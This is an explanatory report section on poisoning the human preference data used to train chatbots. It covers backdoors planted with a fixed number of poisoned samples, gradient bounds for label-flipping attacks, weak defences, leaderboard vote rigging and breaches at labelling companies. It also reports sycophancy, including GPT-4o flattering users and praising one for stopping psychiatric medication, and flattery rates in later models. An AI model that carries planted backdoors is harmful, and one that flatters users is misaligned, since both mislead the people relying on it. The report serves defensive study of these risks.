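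The checker worked as intended. It tested only whether the final answer was right, so it could reward a response that was both correct and harmful. A developer who takes problems from outside sources therefore needs to check the prompts as well as the answer key, and to score safety separately during this stage.

### A number or a share?

Collecting more honest data can protect a model if an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, but not if a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough. Theory has mostly supported the first possibility, while experiments have mostly supported the second.

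The case for a share is easiest to follow in Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. They study DPO in a simplified policy that scores each answer by adding up weighted features of the text. Let θ be the weights and v the difference between two answers' features, and let o be +1 or −1 depending on which answer the rater preferred. The loss for one comparison is:

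−log σ( o × β × v·(θ − θ_ref) )

Its gradient is −oβv × σ(−z), where z is the expression inside the brackets. Flipping the label changes this to +oβv × σ(z). Since σ(z) and σ(−z) add up to 1, the flip shifts the gradient by oβv, whatever the current weights are. If every answer's feature vector has length at most 1, the shift has length at most 2β.

Training stops where the total gradient is zero. To make it stop at a policy of their own choosing, the attacker must cancel the clean data's gradient at that point, g, so:

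number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

With β = 0.1 and ‖g‖ = 20, the attacker needs at least 100 flips. Because g is a sum over all the comparisons, ten times as much similar data makes g about ten times as long and raises the minimum to about 1,000 flips. Yang and colleagues cite a related result by Nika and others (2025) for attackers who add new pairs instead of flipping existing ones. The number of added pairs needed also grows in proportion to the dataset.

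*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) provides the best-known evidence that poisoning takes a roughly fixed number of samples. About 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining text were enough to plant a backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Hillel and colleagues found something similar with user feedback. With only 100 poisoned items among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before training.

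| Work | Evidence | What the attacker changes | Aim | Effect of more clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nika and others | Theory | Adds preference pairs | A complete target policy | Needs proportionally more poison |
| Yang and colleagues | Theory, simplified DPO | Flips existing labels | A complete target policy | Raises the minimum number of flips |
| Souly and others | Experiments, mainly in pretraining | Adds documents | One response to a trigger | Hardly any |
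| Hillel and colleagues | Experiment with KTO | Adds user feedback | One false claim | Little, up to 100 clean items for each poisoned one |

The attackers in the theory want to impose a complete policy, so every clean comparison that disagrees with that policy works against them. A backdoor requires only one change, on inputs that clean data almost never contain. Suppose the trigger is a separate feature in the simplified policy and appears in none of the clean comparisons. The clean data then have no effect on that feature's weight, however many comparisons there are. Only the term that keeps the weights near the reference model's limits the change, and if its strength is fixed, the number of added pairs needed is fixed too. Hillel and colleagues explain their result in much the same way.

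So an attack's success probably depends on the attacker's share of the data about the target, rather than their share of the whole dataset. For a secret trigger, that share is 100%, however large the dataset is. For a popular subject, such as whether a well-known company is honest, thousands of other people's labels would counteract the attacker's.

This argument is still unsettled for RLHF. Rando and Tramèr varied the amount of poison in a dataset of one size, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the dataset. Guo's datasets differed in size by less than a factor of two. None of these studies held the number of dishonest labels constant while greatly enlarging the dataset for a reward model and PPO.

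### Which defences have evidence behind them

Rando and Tramèr suggest in a footnote that one person could write each prompt and another label the answers. They did not test this, but the arithmetic is promising. If one rater in 20 is a conspirator and the developer assigns the labelling at random, conspirators will label only one in 20 of the prompts that contain their trigger. Their dishonest labels make up 0.25% of the data, and honest raters label the other 95% of the prompts with the trigger, which teaches the reward model to ignore it. The separation is impossible where users vote on replies to their own prompts, and it doesn't help against a trigger that already occurs in other people's writing.

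These experiments also did not test limits on how much feedback each contributor can give. InstructGPT's 40 or so raters ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, an average of 2.5% each, so two of them working together would have reached Rando and Tramèr's 5%. With user feedback, a limit of ten votes per account would force an attacker who needed 200 votes to run 20 accounts. How much harder that makes an attack depends on how easily the company can spot false accounts.

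A rater who reverses only a small share of labels is hard to detect by looking for disagreement with other raters. If honest raters agree with one another 73% of the time, a rater who reverses one label in ten still agrees with them about 68% of the time. To distinguish that rater from an honest one with reasonable confidence, a developer needs second labels on nearly 400 of the rater's comparisons, and many developers pay for only one label per comparison.

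Filters that search the data or the model for statistical oddities have done poorly in tests. Dutta and colleagues tried six published defences on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, trained on data that was 10% poisoned. The attack worked 79.5% of the time with no defence, and between 69.7% and 76.4% of the time with five of the six. The sixth, which blends the poisoned model's parameters with those of another model, cut the rate to 53.7%. A language model that inspected the data did better when the researchers told it more about the kind of trigger to expect, but a real developer wouldn't have that information.

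Filtering works even less well against traits spread through the whole dataset. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the pairs that seemed most responsible for sycophancy in OLMo 3, but this had little effect. Changing the source of the answers did more. When the DPO data came from many models and GPT-4.1 chose between their answers, training increased sycophancy by less than half as much as training on the full dataset did.

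Mathematics can rule out some attacks altogether. For their simplified DPO, Yang and colleagues prove that no set of K flips can bring the gradient within ε of zero at the attacker's target if:

(‖g‖ − ε)² > B² × (K + μK(K − 1))

B is the largest shift that one flip can cause, and μ measures how closely any two shifts line up, from 0 to 1. With B = 0.2, μ = 0.2 and ε = 0, a gradient longer than about 9.1 rules out every attack with 100 flips, whereas the simpler bound requires one longer than 20. If many comparisons resemble one another, μ is close to 1 and the two thresholds are nearly equal. The guarantee applies to one specified target at a time. In a real network, a flip's effect also depends on the current parameters, so no developer can yet certify a chatbot this way.

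Inspecting preference data before training has given the most encouraging results for detecting hidden traits. Hu and colleagues search for an instruction that, given to a model that has not been trained on the data, would explain the data almost as well as training on it. When pairs had been selected for sycophancy or hostility, at least one of three searches usually produced an instruction from which a language model could guess the trait, but this almost never happened with random pairs. However, they tested the method only on data they had built to carry a trait, and a single instruction is likely to capture only the strongest effect in a dataset.

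Kim and Choi propose testing a judge before training by having it score a sample of the student's answers and measuring whether its scores correlate with a particular trait. In their tests on harshness, rudeness and persuasiveness, this identified the settings in which nothing would transfer and predicted which direction the others would first move, though two of those later reversed during training. The developer also has to name each trait to look for, so the check is better suited to finding known concerns than a trait an attacker has chosen in secret.

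## What has been observed in deployed systems

Researchers who simulate an ordinary user poisoning a model assume that the company trains on its users' votes. In April 2025 OpenAI added such votes to the training of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company's two accounts of the episode don't suggest that anyone voted dishonestly.

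### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company updated the model. Staff tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in one candidate. They used supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers.

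The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The candidate generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test prompts. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, in which the company gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with other people's. However, some staff who tried it by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The launch process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it.

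OpenAI chose to trust good test results over a few testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a commentary, considered it the company's biggest mistake in the affair. The A/B tests were a poor check on this fault because they measured users' approval, which the new reward had trained the model to win. If people like undeserved praise, it raises both the reward and the test result.

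The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Users soon posted examples of the model's responses, including one in which it congratulated someone for stopping prescribed psychiatric medication. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

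### How much of it was the thumbs?

OpenAI reported that the update combined several changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the tests looked good. It was less certain about what caused the sycophancy. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed, and that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

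Neither account says how heavily the new reward was weighted, or compares the update with a version trained without that reward. OpenAI's claim is therefore weaker than the common summary that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data made ChatGPT sycophantic.

Several changes could each look harmless but together make a model much less candid, as the ideal solution of the RLHF objective shows. In an invented example, suppose the reference model gives a candid reply and a flattering one equally often, the combined reward is 0.30 higher for the candid reply, and β is 0.1. The ideal policy is then candid 95% of the time. If one change reduces the reward gap by 0.12, the policy is candid 86% of the time, a drop that improvements elsewhere could easily outweigh. After three such changes, the gap is −0.06 and the policy is candid only 35% of the time.

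The two accounts also differ slightly about what was new. The earlier one, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, and says that this time the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". The later one describes the reward based on this data as an addition. Willison was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using the data in this way for the first time, after collecting it for a couple of years. OpenAI may have used the data less directly before, but it didn't explain the discrepancy.

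The case is still the best public example of the amplification that theory predicts, because OpenAI had the training records and blamed its own reward. It also suggests that a reward can restrain sycophancy as well as encourage it, if OpenAI is right that its main reward signal had been doing so. The source of that signal matters, because if it came from paid raters, one source of human feedback had been correcting for another.

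### What companies now do with user feedback

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said it would take hands-on testing more seriously, try some models on volunteers first and announce even subtle updates. It said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when using feedback, but it did not promise in either account to stop training on thumbs data.

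Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target than someone's reaction to a single answer. It isn't a complete remedy, because a person who relies on a flattering chatbot may stay satisfied for a long time.

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model in ChatGPT. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included when users switched models and which responses they preferred. This training affects which model answers a user without changing the models themselves.

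Companies also use feedback to find failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test using conversations in which users had reported a factual error from an earlier model. The new model repeated the errors significantly less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a similar use of conversations that people had shared by pressing a thumbs button.

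Using feedback to build tests is safer than turning it straight into a reward, because the vote doesn't push the model towards any particular answer. A false report can still distort a test, and the test may influence later training. Staff can also check the complaint before anything depends on it.

### Sycophancy in later models

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring its responses for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower scores mean less sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of the fast model's responses was 69% lower than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% lower for paying users.

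The A/B result is the stronger evidence of the two because it comes from real traffic. But a model trained to satisfy a particular grader may learn to make errors that the grader doesn't detect. If OpenAI used the same grader, or a similar one, to measure the improvement, the figures could overstate it.

Anthropic measured how often Claude was sycophantic with real users. From a million conversations in March and April 2026, it picked out about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Although relationship questions made up only 12% of the 38,000, they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations.

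Claude users pushed back more often on relationship advice than on other subjects, and sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations with pushback, compared with 9% of those without. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for the model to stay neutral when it has only one person's account of a quarrel.

Anthropic then created artificial relationship problems based on the ways people push back. Claude wrote two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles. To test the next model, Opus 4.7, the researchers gave it the first part of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, as though it had written those replies. According to the classifier, which was also a Claude model, Opus 4.7's rate of sycophancy on relationship questions was half that of Opus 4.6, and it improved on other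 subjects too. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of this came from the new training data, because many other things changed between the models.

In its June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says sycophancy has markedly improved since Sonnet 4.6, but qualifies this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses. A developer who tests only for excessive agreement could reduce flattery but end up with a model that discourages people without good reason.

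Independent tests show a less favourable trend. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 102 models from 17 companies the same 60 opening messages, in which a user facing a decision says which way they are leaning. The models included those behind the leading chatbots of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and they found no significant change in this imbalance since 2024.

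Gubailovsky, writing in the Russian magazine TechInsider, reports on a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Almost half of them disappeared within an average of 16 months after they were first described, but three got worse, including sycophancy.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the developers' figures, because the tests measure different things. A model can stop praising users effusively and still argue mostly for whatever they already want to do. Keough (2026) argues in *The Granularity Gap* that pass/fail tests hide differences of degree, and instead scored 8,830 responses from three generations of Google's Gemini on five-point scales. Test conditions also affect the results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study in which asking "are you sure?" made ten models change their answers 46% of the time on average, and another in which phrasing the user's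 claim as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed the measured sycophancy. It also warns that automatic judges of sycophancy often haven't been checked against people's perceptions.

A model may change its answer even without pressure from the user, because it samples its tokens at random. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a test of eleven commercial models, deals with this by pairing each conversation with a control that differs only in the user's line. If a model changed 20% of its answers after a challenge and 8% in the control, the challenge would account for 12 percentage points.

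### What users want, and what it does to them

Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions on topics such as investments, gifts and public policy. Some of them first discussed the decision with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In some of these conversations, the researchers had instructed the model to be more sycophantic than usual.

Participants rated the conversations with extra sycophancy as slightly less useful and enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this last difference was only marginally significant. Cheng and colleagues had found that people preferred sycophantic replies, but they compared them with replies designed not to be sycophantic. People may like about as much agreement as ordinary chatbots already give them. If so, honest user feedback would make a blunt model more agreeable but wouldn't make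 a flattering one much more so.

The ordinary chatbots were sycophantic, with 62% of their arguments supporting the user's leaning. Talking to them still moved people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of the 249 researchers who made predictions, 82% had expected the gap to widen. When the model was more sycophantic, with 77% of its arguments supporting the user, the gap barely narrowed. Most likely, people learn something from the advice and partly allow for its bias. The experiment covered only single decisions, with far lower emotional stakes than a long conversation during a crisis.

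In one lawsuit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that "heightened sycophancy" was a design feature of ChatGPT and contributed to their son's death. Even a ruling against OpenAI wouldn't show that RLHF had produced ChatGPT's replies, because pretraining text, SFT examples, the system prompt and the conversation itself all affect what a chatbot writes.

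### Votes on a public leaderboard

LMArena's votes determine a model's public ranking, and they also enter training, for example through the judge that Nvidia used for Nemotron 3 Super. Both uses give people a reason to influence the votes.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 and advertised its Maverick model's second-place score on LMArena. The version on the site was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. Its replies were long, enthusiastic and full of emojis. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the votes along with the answers being judged, changed its rules and added the downloadable version, which ranked around 32nd.

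The voters in this case labelled honestly, and Meta's model did well at what the site measures. The gap between the two versions shows how much a model's style can affect its ranking. LMArena's own early analysis found that style and tone had been an important factor.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before the launch. Picking the best of many entries inflates a score even without any tuning. If all 27 were equally good, and chance errors in their ratings had a standard deviation of 10 points, the top one would score about 20 points too high on average. New votes after release would remove this chance inflation, but not any advantage from suiting the voters' taste. LMArena disputed several of the paper's claims and defended testing before release as useful to developers and users.

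Dishonest voting could also distort LMArena's leaderboard. The site hides the names of the two models until the visitor has voted, so a cheater first has to work out which model wrote which answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) could identify the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time. In an offline simulation of the site, roughly a thousand votes were then enough to change the leaderboard.

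A few hundred false votes can change a model's rank on the site. Suppose a model has won half of 10,000 votes against equally strong opponents. Adding 500 false wins raises its share to 52.4% and its rating by about 17 points, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Models near the top are often less than 17 points apart.

Any one model appears in only about 1% of new contests, so a cheat who voted only when the favoured model appeared would need some 50,000 conversations to cast those 500 votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a cheat can also use contests between the favoured model's rivals, because every vote affects the ratings of some models. In simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's ranking.

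LMArena's developers worked with Huang's team on defences. The site already limited how fast people could vote and tried to detect bots and malicious users, and the team reported that the site was adding logins and stronger checks for automated visitors. These measures make an attack harder, but they can't distinguish people who honestly prefer one company's models from people paid to vote for them.

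Votes cast to rig a ranking could also influence later models trained on them, though whoever cast them probably doesn't care about that. If a cheat always picked the same company's model, a reward model trained on enough of those votes would come to favour whatever distinguishes that company's writing, much as OLMo 3 picked up sycophancy in Blank and colleagues' study. A thousand such votes would be 0.7% of a set of 140,000 conversations. Nobody has shown that rigged votes have affected a released model in this way.

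### Breaches at labelling companies

Companies that supply human labels have had security failures too. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, which had helped to hire InstructGPT's raters, kept instructions and other material for clients including Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs. Business Insider found 85 documents, totalling thousands of pages, that anyone with the link could open. Anyone could also edit some of them, and some listed contractors' names and private email addresses. Scale said it was investigating and had switched off public sharing from its systems. Business Insider found no sign that an attacker had used the documents.

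The same month, Inc. magazine reported, based on internal documents, that Scale had struggled with contractors who submitted gibberish or other worthless work on a project for Google. Scale disputed the story and said its safeguards removed such work before customers received anything. Only this report concerns the quality of labels, and it describes contractors trying to get paid for little effort rather than to change a model.

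Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data, confirmed to TechCrunch at the end of March 2026 that it had been breached. Attackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source program for connecting software to language models, and Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Wired then reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor. OpenAI told Wired that it was investigating whether the incident had exposed its training data.

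None of these reports confirms that anyone altered a label. An attacker who can read data can steal it, but to poison it they must also be able to change it and get the changes past the customer's checks. A leak can still help a later attacker, because rater instructions show which answers a developer wants to reward and a list of contractors shows whom to impersonate or bribe.

### The record of real attacks

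There is no publicly confirmed case of preference poisoning in a commercial language model, but attackers have used dishonest feedback against other commercial systems. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on preventing abuse, wrote in 2018 that spammers had reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers had a financial motive and could open many accounts. The same could be true of someone who wanted a chatbot to recommend a product.

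A developer's own staff can also interfere with training. In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. The company said its commercial products were unaffected. The case didn't involve preference labels.

The absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has poisoned a commercial model. Outsiders can't inspect the preference data, and a backdoor with a secret trigger wouldn't appear in ordinary use. A company that found one would have commercial reasons to fix it quietly. If only one successful attack in 20 became public, finding no public case would lower the odds of a past attack by 5%.

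The record is more informative about crude attacks. A poisoned model that behaved badly with everyone would attract attention quickly, as GPT-4o did over a weekend. But noticing a change is easier than tracing it to particular labels. OpenAI had the data, the earlier model and a list of everything it had changed, but still offered only an early assessment of what had gone wrong.
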